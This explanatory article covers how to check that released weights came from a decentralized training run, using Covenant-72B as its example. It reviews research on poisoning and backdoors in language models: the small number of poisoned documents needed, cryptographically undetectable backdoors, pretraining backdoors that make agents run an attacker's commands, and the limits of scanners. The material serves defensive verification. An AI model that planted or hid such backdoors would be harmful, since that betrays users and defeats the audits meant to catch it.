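# Verifying that released model weights came from the decentralized training run they are said to come from

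## How a decentralized run produces weights, and what its announcement claims

Decentralized training builds a large AI model on computers that belong to many parties and exchange results over the ordinary internet. Large models are more commonly trained on one company's cluster in a data center, where thousands of chips share fast private links. In a decentralized run, the organizer (the team that designs the run) supplies the code and data, and contributors (the parties that lend their computers) do most of the calculation. At the end, the organizer publishes the trained model as a file that anyone can download.

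A weights file does not by itself show which training run produced it. An organizer could hold a public run for months and then publish weights from a separate, private one. Both files would contain billions of numbers unreadable to a person, and both models might answer questions equally well. Verifying a release means finding evidence, available to people outside the run, that ties the file to the announced starting point, data, code and contributions.

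Covenant-72B, a language model from March 2026, is a convenient example because its organizer, Covenant AI, documented the training run in some detail. Covenant AI coordinated the run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens for AI-related work. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call it the largest collaborative run of its kind in model size and computing power. 0G Labs (2026), a rival company, disputes this and claims to have trained a model one and a half times as large in July 2025. Both companies are making claims about their own work.

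### Weights, training steps, checkpoints and hashes

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Covenant-72B has 72,747,327,488 weights, which fill about 145 gigabytes at two bytes each. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* distinguishes "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, from "open-source" models, a term some in the industry reserve for releases that also include the training code and other data. The distinction matters here because someone who has only the weights has nothing to compare them with.

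Training starts from essentially random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and has the model predict each next token. It computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

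Contributors to Covenant-72B ran the AdamW optimizer on their own machines. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update to that weight. The weights alone therefore do not determine the next step. Continuing the run exactly requires the whole training state, which consists of the weights, these averages, the position in the data and the position of the random-number generator.

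A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Teams save checkpoints to recover from crashes and sometimes publish them during the run. Covenant AI's earlier release page, *Covenant72B*, offered a checkpoint saved after the model had processed 420 billion tokens.

A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a file of any size. With the common function SHA-256, it is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one bit anywhere in the 145 gigabytes gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have identical weights by comparing hashes, but this doesn't show how the weights were produced.

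### One round of training

In a data center, machines exchange gradients after every step. That would take far too long over household or office connections, so decentralized runs let each contributor take many steps alone before exchanging results. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, made this work for language models. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo designed to shrink the messages as well. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo. Training proceeds in rounds, each with the same parts.

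At the start of round *t*, all synchronized contributors hold the same shared weights, $\theta^{(t)}$. In this run, each contributor has at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and has already downloaded its assigned portion of the data. It runs $H = 30$ local steps with AdamW, each on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 11.8 million tokens per round. The organizer set a fixed window of 20 minutes for this. Afterwards, each contributor *r* holds slightly different weights, $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$, because each trained on different text.

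The contributor then subtracts its new weights from the old ones:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

The result is the pseudo-gradient. Like a gradient, it has one number per weight and plays the same role in merging, but it sums up 30 steps instead of one.

An uncompressed pseudo-gradient has one value for every weight in the model, so the contributor compresses it before sending it. The contributor splits the pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each chunk and rounds those to 2 bits each. Recording the position of each kept value takes another 12 bits, so a chunk needs 64 × 14 bits, or about 0.22 bits per weight. Compared with 32 bits per weight, this is the more than 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report, and it reduces an update from roughly 290 gigabytes to about 2.

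The contributor does not throw the remainder away. It keeps a private list, the error-feedback buffer $e_r$, of everything it has not yet sent, and adds this to the next round's pseudo-gradient before compressing:

$$\widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)})\big), \qquad e_r^{(t+1)} = \beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

Here Top-*k* selects the largest values, *Q* rounds them, and $\beta = 0.95$ is a factor that gradually shrinks old leftovers. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues on a model of 512 million weights with eight workers, SparseLoCo reached a slightly lower loss than DiLoCo (2.70 against 2.76) with messages of 17 megabytes instead of 512. The buffer makes an update harder to check later, because what a contributor sends in round 500 depends on what it held back in earlier rounds, and the buffer normally never leaves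 the contributor's machines.

Each contributor then writes its compressed update to its own online storage bucket, which the others can read. A participant called a validator scores the updates, mainly by testing whether each one lowers the loss on samples of text, and chooses which to merge. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round. The merge could include updates from at most 20 of them, and included 16.9 on average.

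All contributors download the selected updates and average them, each on its own machines, and then move the shared weights by the result:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

*R* is the number of merged updates, and $\alpha$ is the outer learning rate, which sets how far the shared weights move. Suppose one weight is 0.500, and two contributors end their local steps with 0.496 and 0.498. Ignoring compression, their pseudo-gradients for this weight are 0.004 and 0.002, the average is 0.003, and with $\alpha = 1$ the new shared value is 0.497. Anyone who repeats the merge also needs the rescaling rule used in the actual run, which the formula omits. Before averaging, the software rescales updates relative to their median size so that no single contributor can dominate with an abnormally large one.

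Because every participant applies the same arithmetic to the same updates, they all arrive at the same new weights without a central server distributing them, and the next round begins. Communication took about 70 seconds a round on average. The final checkpoint is numbered 6,190, so the run took about 91 days of computing if every round kept to schedule.

The run trained on an estimated 1.1 trillion tokens. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, explains that the exact number can't be determined because contributors send only pseudo-gradients, which don't show how much text was used to compute them. The team instead multiplies the number of contributors by the intended batch size, sequence length and number of local steps, then corrects for failed uploads. Multiplying the published averages without that correction gives about 1.23 trillion, so the correction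 may explain the difference.

### Who decides what

The organizer chooses the model's design, the data, the optimizer and the baseline code. In Covenant-72B it also tokenized the text in advance and put it online in portions for contributors to download. It kept making changes after the run launched on 12 September 2025. Around the 80,000th local step it held the local learning rate flat for 13,500 steps, because participation was lower than the schedule assumed. At about 110,000 local steps, when the loss began to level off, it cut $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65. For the last 90 rounds it switched to a different data mixture. These are ordinary engineering decisions that teams in data centers also make, but a checker who does not know the exact round of each change will compute different weights from there on.

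On Bittensor, validators decide whose work counts. They put up tokens as a stake, which they can lose for dishonesty. Several validators can score the same contributors, but in practice one matters most. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring system Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. In their design, the validator with the highest stake names the updates to merge and supplies the checkpoints from which latecomers start. They chose this for simplicity and note that later versions could spread out both powers. According to Covenant AI's progress report, the leading validator was also responsible for checkpoints in the 72B run, and its crashes could put contributors out of sync with each other. A run can therefore depend on one party for its reference copy of the weights even when its contributors' computers are spread around the world.

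Covenant AI has since left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, has accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more power than the image of an open network suggests. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. The ones it lists concern payments, moderation rights and token sales, not the weights.

Contributors receive a baseline script, but they may rewrite it, tune its settings or process more text than it requires, and Gauntlet rewards them if the result is a better update. In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues distinguish rewarding useful updates, however they were produced, from verification in the strict sense, which aims to show that a machine performed one exact, prescribed calculation.

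Runs also differ in who may contribute. In a whitelisted run, the organizer approves each party before it joins. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on up to 14 machines at a time, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion weights, both worked this way. A permissionless run such as Covenant-72B has no approval step. A newcomer creates a storage bucket, posts its location and a key for reading it on the blockchain, and starts submitting. It will hardly be competitive, though, without eight B200 chips or the equivalent.

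The organizer of a whitelisted run can say who took part, but outsiders have to trust its account. A permissionless run lets a suspicious outsider join and watch from within, but an attacker can join just as easily, and participants are identified only by registration numbers, not by the names of people or companies.

### Five claims in one announcement

On the release page, Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B*, the organizer describes a model "trained entirely from scratch" on 1.1 trillion tokens of English text, by more than 20 participants around the world whom nobody had to approve. A reader will take this to mean that these weights came from this run. That short sentence contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

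1. The published file is the last checkpoint of the run.
2. That checkpoint is the starting weights plus the recorded updates, merged by the stated rule.
3. Each contributor computed its updates from the declared data with the declared code.
4. The named contributors did the work.
5. Nobody changed the model afterwards.

Any of these claims can be false while others are true. An organizer might publish the run's true last checkpoint and a complete, correct record of merging, even though some contributors had trained on text of their own choosing. Or the organizer might have computed every update correctly, but done it all itself under dozens of registrations.

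Checking whether the released file is the last checkpoint means comparing it with another copy of the final weights. Every synchronized contributor in the final round computed those weights on its own machines, so some twenty parties besides the organizer could in principle make the comparison. They would have to compare copies saved at the same precision, because saving the weights at a lower precision changes the bits even without tampering.

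Checking the claim about merging requires only arithmetic, not training. The inputs are the starting weights, every merged update, the validator's selection for every round, the rescaling rule and the value of $\alpha$ at each point. The check cannot show whether an update should have been merged.

The origin of the updates is the hardest of the five to establish, and in a run like Covenant-72B the strict form of the claim is false, since the rules allow contributors to alter the code. A weaker version might hold, that honest training on the assigned text could have produced each update. Checking even this requires an exact declaration, and the public documents do not quite agree on the training data. The release page lists a single dataset, DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text. Lidin and colleagues add that the final 14.2 billion tokens came from a blend that was about three quarters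 instructions, synthetic web text, code and mathematics.

The paper's description of the model also contains a smaller mismatch. It gives a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens and a single embedding table used for both input and output. But the paper's total number of weights is exactly right only if the model has two separate tables and the 262,144 tokens listed on the release page. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but it would stop a checker who tried to rebuild the model from the paper.

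The organizer counted at least 70 distinct registration numbers over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several numbers. The Gauntlet paper treats multiple registration as a known way to cheat, and its payment formula discourages it by favoring one strong entry over many weak ones. The number of independent participants could therefore be higher or lower than 70.

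The last claim, that nobody changed the model afterwards, follows from the first on the day of release if the organizer publishes the base model untouched. It still needs separate attention because files on a hosting page can change later, and because many people will use only the chat version. Covenant AI made that version by training the finished model further on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and exercises. The team ran these 57,000 additional steps offline, outside the network. No validator scored them, and no contributor held a copy of the result. On the chat model's release page, Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat*, the history of one file shows that a single account uploaded a folder. For this version, the claim has to be that the released file differs from the run's last checkpoint only by the declared fine-tuning, but the run's public record ends before that fine-tuning begins.

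## Where an organizer could insert a backdoor, and why testing the finished model does not settle it

A false claim in a release announcement can be harmless, such as when an organizer forgets to mention a change of learning rate. Security researchers worry more about a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, an everyday phrase or a topic. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for. A backdoor is in the weights, so there is no code to scan.

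### Where hidden behaviour can enter

The organizer has the most opportunities to plant a backdoor, though contributors and outsiders could plant one too. It supplies the starting weights, a file of random-looking numbers in which a deliberate pattern would be hard to see. It also prepares the training text. In Covenant-72B, the text reached contributors already tokenized, as lists of numbers instead of readable documents. The organizer usually chooses the seeds too, which are numbers from which a program generates its random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the documents.

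The organizer also writes the client code, and any contributor who runs it unaltered trains the model toward whatever goal the code sets. Whoever selects the updates to merge can add one of their own under a registration number that looks like any other. Covenant-72B's rescaling rule limits how far one oversized update can move the weights in a round, but the holder of that number can submit another in the next round. The organizer can also edit the weights after the last round, before publishing the base model or during the fine-tuning that produces the chat version.

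### How much poisoned text a backdoor needs

Earlier work on data poisoning (planting harmful documents in the training text) assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that text. Under this assumption, large models are hard to poison because even a small share of their training text is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

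They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models read about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half came only from the two smaller sizes and read half or twice as many tokens per weight. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained an ordinary opening, the trigger and then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the output's perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

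Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents also mattered far more than their share when the team trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned finished chat models to comply with harmful requests.

Suppose the same number of poisoned documents sufficed for Covenant-72B. Its 6,190 rounds of 30 local steps, with 16.9 merged contributors on average, come to about 3.1 million training steps. If each poisoned document fell into a different step, about one step in 12,500 would contain any poison, so a checker who replays steps at random would need a large sample to hit even one. The poison would make up about one in 2.6 million training tokens, and a single contributor processes 28 times that much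 text in one round. This is an extrapolation, since Covenant-72B is more than five times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and Souly and colleagues did not test updates that contributors compress and average.

Souly and colleagues note that backdoors more complex than producing gibberish or switching language may need more poisoned documents. They did not test whether a backdoor from the main training phase survives the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A checker should therefore look especially hard at the end of a run, where little clean training follows. In Covenant-72B, the organizer also switched to a different data mixture at that stage.

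In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. The largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's files, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string.

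The main dose in this experiment was more than 200 times the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used, but the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model with about 500,000 tokens.

Hu and colleagues also ran checks that an ordinary buyer might run. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command in response to a set of ordinary command-line requests.

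### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests might close this gap, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that they always can. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that gives a yes-or-no answer. They call a backdoor undetectable if no algorithm with a feasible running time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove that a company can plant backdoors that are undetectable to two kinds of tester.

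If a tester can only query the model, the dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor using a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures that anyone can verify but nobody without the key can forge. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, which flips the answer when the input contains a valid signature and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

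The other tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple kind of model called random Fourier features:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here *x* is the input, and the sign of the sum is the answer. The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random, then trains only the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which they form evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Anyone who knows this direction can add a small fixed vector to any input and shift every cosine by about half a period. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Without knowing the direction, telling the layered vectors apart from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain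 problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The dishonest trainer still uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

The second construction may not carry over to language models, because it depends on random weights that stay fixed, whereas a language model's starting weights change over many thousands of training steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The signature construction works on any classifier, and they prove that it can be made to withstand further training. But it adds parts to the network that they do not try to hide from someone who inspects the weights.

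Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot install a trigger rule purely through training examples if the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples. If an attacker could install a rule by training on examples labelled "trigger" or "no trigger", a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and obtain a model that recognizes the same triggers. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

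The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, so it does not help someone who has just downloaded a new model. It also does not cover training texts that an attacker has optimized against a secret key. Still, it helps locate the cryptographic danger, because an organizer can write directly into the weights or control the random numbers, and Kaneko's limit applies to neither.

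### What scanners find in finished models

Few attackers will use cryptographic methods to hide a backdoor, so practical scanners are still worth running. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorize their poisoned training data. It extracts memorized text from a model and uses it to reconstruct possible triggers, guided by the changes a trigger causes in the model's outputs and inner workings. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

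Sampling text from a model without a prompt reveals less about a backdoor when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

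In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights each, to test such methods. They assume an auditor who has the weights and knows what behaviour to fear, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy for comparison. Searches that used the model's gradients never recovered the planted trigger. These searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying a list of about 24,000 random tokens worked better, and the true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings.

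However, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list themselves. A checker could try all 262,144 tokens in Covenant-72B's vocabulary one by one, but a two-token trigger could be any of about 69 billion pairs, and a trigger that is a topic wouldn't appear on any list of tokens. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that some backdoors shifted a model's score on a truthfulness benchmark by up to ten points relative to a clean model trained in the same way, but someone checking a public release has no such clean model for comparison.

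Other methods have similar gaps. BAIT, a scanner that won the language-model track of the TrojAI detection competition, looks for answers that follow too predictably from their first words. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that BAIT doesn't apply when the harmful answer varies with the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites probes that read a model's internal activity and, in controlled tests, detect almost without error when it is about to misbehave. These probes are useful for monitoring a model in service, but they can't reveal a backdoor until somebody supplies the trigger. A hit from any of these tools is good reason to reject a model, but a clean scan is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, particularly when it has 72 billion weights.

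### Undeclared changes and poisoned recipes

Replay repeats the recorded computation and compares the result with the record, so it does not require guessing the trigger. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a model of 1.6 billion weights whose training steps anyone can repeat bit for bit. They argue that statistical checks of a training run can miss a backdoor because a few documents are enough to plant one, whereas an exact audit exposes any use of undisclosed data.

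Replay only checks whether the run matches what the organizer declared. If the declared dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, an honest replay trains on the same documents, computes the same updates and produces the same backdoored weights, so every comparison succeeds. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove biases from a model, but say that it lets the auditor be certain which ones may be present. That is too optimistic for backdoors, because the auditor learns exactly which text the model was trained on but still has to find the harmful part of it.

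The table shows how this distinction applies to each insertion point. "Log replay" means applying the recorded updates again, and "step replay" means redoing the training computation.

| Insertion point | What exposes an undeclared change | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Regenerating them from the declared seed | A specially prepared file, declared as the starting point |
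| Training data | Step replay on the declared data | Poisoned documents in the declared data |
| Data order and seeds | Step replay with the declared seeds | Seeds that the organizer selected for their effect |
| Client code | Step replay with the declared code | A harmful training goal in the published code |
| Merging | Log replay, if the log omits the extra update | A logged update from the organizer's own registration, if contributors may choose their data and code |
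| After the last round | Comparing the file with contributors' copies | A declared fine-tuning stage on poisoned data |

Replay is thus most effective against secret edits to the weights, and Kaneko's argument does not rule out that such edits could contain a cryptographically hidden backdoor. Replay does not detect poisoned documents, but they have to remain in the declared data, where other people can read them.

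### Searching the declared data

This suggests responding to poisoned recipes by publishing the data and letting others search it. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and defenders can then adapt their inspection. Searches can also continue for years after a release, using methods that did not exist when the organizer fixed the data. If someone later catches the model misbehaving, investigators can look for the documents that caused the behavior.

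For Covenant-72B's main phase, the search could begin by comparing the served portions with DCLM-baseline, the public collection that the organizer declared and other people had assembled. Any served text that is missing from the collection would need an explanation. The collection itself could still contain malicious text, because it comes from the web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

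Reading the training text may not be enough either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a model with a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, to write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that visibly referred to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models acquired the bias, and in another version of the experiment they showed it only after a password. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably prevented this, including filtering by a language model given the exact details of the attack and rewriting every answer in different words. Some of the same filters did stop conventional data poisoning.

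This result applies more directly to small, curated stages such as the chat fine-tuning, where the organizer may supply all of the text, than to a run's main phase. The experiments fine-tuned models on at most 52,000 examples, and usually all of them were poisoned. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. To reach a comparable share of a trillion tokens, an attacker would have to replace much of the dataset.

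The experiment by Hu and colleagues is the more relevant warning for the main phase. Their most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose in many styles, without the chat-transcript formatting that a filter could look for. A search of the declared data will probably catch careless poisoning and raises the risk for an organizer who tries it, but it can't prove that the data are clean.

### Why the organizer should not choose the seeds

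Seeds need separate treatment because a reviewer can read a poisoned document, but a maliciously chosen seed looks much like any other random number. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that if the trainer supplies the randomness, it could deliver a backdoored model even after proving to the client that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. They propose three remedies: the client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly using a protocol that works as long as at least one of them is honest.

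For Open-1B, one training seed and the list of data files determine the order of every document. If the organizer must also generate the starting weights from a short published seed with a standard program, it loses the freedom to shape them that the layered vectors of the Fourier construction require. It could still try thousands of seeds in private and keep the one that suits it best. Goldwasser and colleagues do not show that such a search could plant a backdoor in a language model, but ruling out the search takes almost no effort.

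The organizer would first publish hashes of the code and data, then take the seed from a source outside its control, because an organizer who knew the seed in advance could adapt the data to it. The seed could be the hash of a blockchain block that did not exist when the organizer published, or a number made by combining secret shares from several independent contributors. If the run starts from an existing model, choosing the seed this way is not enough, because someone would also have to verify the earlier training that produced that model's weights.

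## Checkpoint hashes, signatures and timestamps

A commitment is a short value that someone publishes early so that they cannot later swap the data behind it unnoticed. Hashes of code and data published before the seed is chosen are one example. An organizer can also commit to a checkpoint by signing its hash, to show who published it, and posting both in a dated public record that the organizer cannot alter.

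### Hashing one checkpoint or thousands

To hash a checkpoint, a program first writes the weights as a single string of bytes in a fixed order. SHA-256 splits the string into 64-byte blocks. It mixes the first block with a fixed starting value, mixes the result with the second block, and so on through the last block, which gives the hash. Each block needs the result from the one before, so the work can't be split among many processors. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, Intel Labs, 2025) puts the time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes on an ordinary processor. That delay hardly matters once per run, but it would add up if a team hashed the weights after every training step.

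A Merkle tree avoids the long sequence by hashing pieces separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. The pieces can be a model's tensors, the tables of numbers that make up its layers. For four tensors A, B, C and D, the final hash, or root, is

$$r = H\big(\,H(H(A)\,\|\,H(B))\;\|\;H(H(C)\,\|\,H(D))\,\big)$$

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Changing one bit in any tensor changes *r*. Someone who knows *r* and wants to check only tensor C needs two more values, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. They hash C, work up the tree and compare the result with *r*, without downloading the other three tensors.

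The number of extra hashes grows by one each time the number of pieces doubles. The pieces can also be whole checkpoints. With one checkpoint for each of Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds, 13 hashes (416 bytes) would be enough to prove that a particular checkpoint belongs to the series.

Hash trees also suit graphics chips, which do many small calculations at once. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) hashed models of up to 1.6 billion weights this way, and their fastest version was generally 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. Their software can also output one hash per layer, which lets a checker see whether fine-tuning changed any layers it was supposed to leave alone.

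### Tying the hash to a publisher

Anyone can post a hash, so the publisher adds a digital signature made with its own secret key. A release also includes configuration files and a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, and an attacker could replace these if only the weights were signed. Publishers therefore usually sign a single manifest that lists all the files and their hashes.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has created a common format for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of version 1.0 of the foundation's signing software in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format that June. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.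 NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

The signature file stores the manifest using in-toto, a general format for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject, here the file names and hashes, and a predicate, which holds the signer's claims about them. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the October 2025 version, describes plans to store further information about the model in the predicate.

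Secret keys can leak, and a leaked key lets an attacker sign anything, so Sigstore, a set of public signing services, uses a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for models. The signer, who may be a person or an automated training program, proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the new key to this account. The software signs the manifest and stores the signature and certificate in a public log. A user later checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

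The result shows that whoever controlled a certain account signed this list of files. Someone who steals the account can sign too. This would leave an entry in the log, but the owner has to watch the log to notice.

### Fixing the date

The organizer can type any date, so proof of the date has to come from someone else. In Sigstore's log, Rekor, each new entry becomes a leaf of a growing Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs the root together with the time. If the operator later removed or altered an entry, the root would no longer match the copies other people had saved. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes its guarantee for such a log conditional on someone preserving and exporting the roots.

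Sigstore's *Security model* calls a Rekor entry a "single-party attestation" that the data existed before a certain time. It adds that the operator could much more easily forge times within a short window than over a long period. When Sigstore announced Rekor v2, a redesigned log, it planned to build in witnessing, in which independent parties confirm that existing entries have not been changed or removed.

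A blockchain spreads the same job over many computers. The organizer puts the 32-byte root into a transaction, and the network includes it in a block. Every block contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry means replacing all later blocks as well. For a run on Bittensor, its chain would be the obvious place to post the root, since contributors already post there when they register. If one party controls the chain, however, the date is little more trustworthy than one from a single log operator.

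Both methods show only that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, and it could have been created much earlier. Adding the newest block's hash to the signed statement proves only that the statement is recent. To establish an earliest date for the checkpoint, the weights themselves would have to depend on the block's hash, for example because the hash determined the order of the training data in that round. Confirming that dependence requires step replay.

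### Signed claims about training

Hashes, signatures and timestamps do not show that any training took place. An organizer could fill 145 gigabytes with random numbers, then hash, sign and log them, and every check would succeed. In its account of model signing, Google (2025) assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a company that wants to protect its models from tampering by outsiders, but outsiders who want to check the organizer would be assuming what they are trying to verify.

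An organizer can also sign claims about how it trained the model. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash) from provenance claims (this process produced it from these inputs) and property claims, such as a test score. A signature on any of these claims proves only that a particular party made it. If the claim turns out to be false, that party can hardly deny having made it, and users can stop trusting them.

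A signed statement is still useful because it has to be specific. For example, Covenant AI's release page and paper describe the training data differently. A signed list of data files with their hashes would have shown which files the organizer meant, though not that contributors used them.

In March 2026, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, proposed a fuller set of claims. Their training claims cover:

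- the datasets, with versions or hashes and the sampling policy
- the training scripts and configuration
- the software environment
- the optimizer settings and random seeds
- the hardware and drivers
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training log and the hashes of the resulting files

A signer would issue claims about a model as in-toto statements through Sigstore. Each statement includes the model's hash, so nobody can attach the statement to a different model. Some of the claims concern safe use, such as whether the release contains program code, what scanners found and which permissions the model needs.

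Tan and colleagues also want organizations to enforce the claims. A program they call a promotion gate checks each model before it enters a trusted system, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signer and comes in a format that can run hidden code on loading. The gate quarantines it until someone repackages it or supplies the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues report no measurements, but they plan to test three kinds of attack, one of them with backdoored checkpoints, and to record delays and false alarms. They accept that the gate's static checks cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a narrower tool, an early proof of concept that verifies a model's signature before software on a cluster can use the model.

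The list of training claims would need additions for a decentralized run, including the merging rule, the hash of every merged update and the validator's selection in each round. The list includes seeds only in hashed form, which prevents the organizer from changing them later, but anyone repeating the training needs the seeds themselves.

### Why commitments must appear during the run

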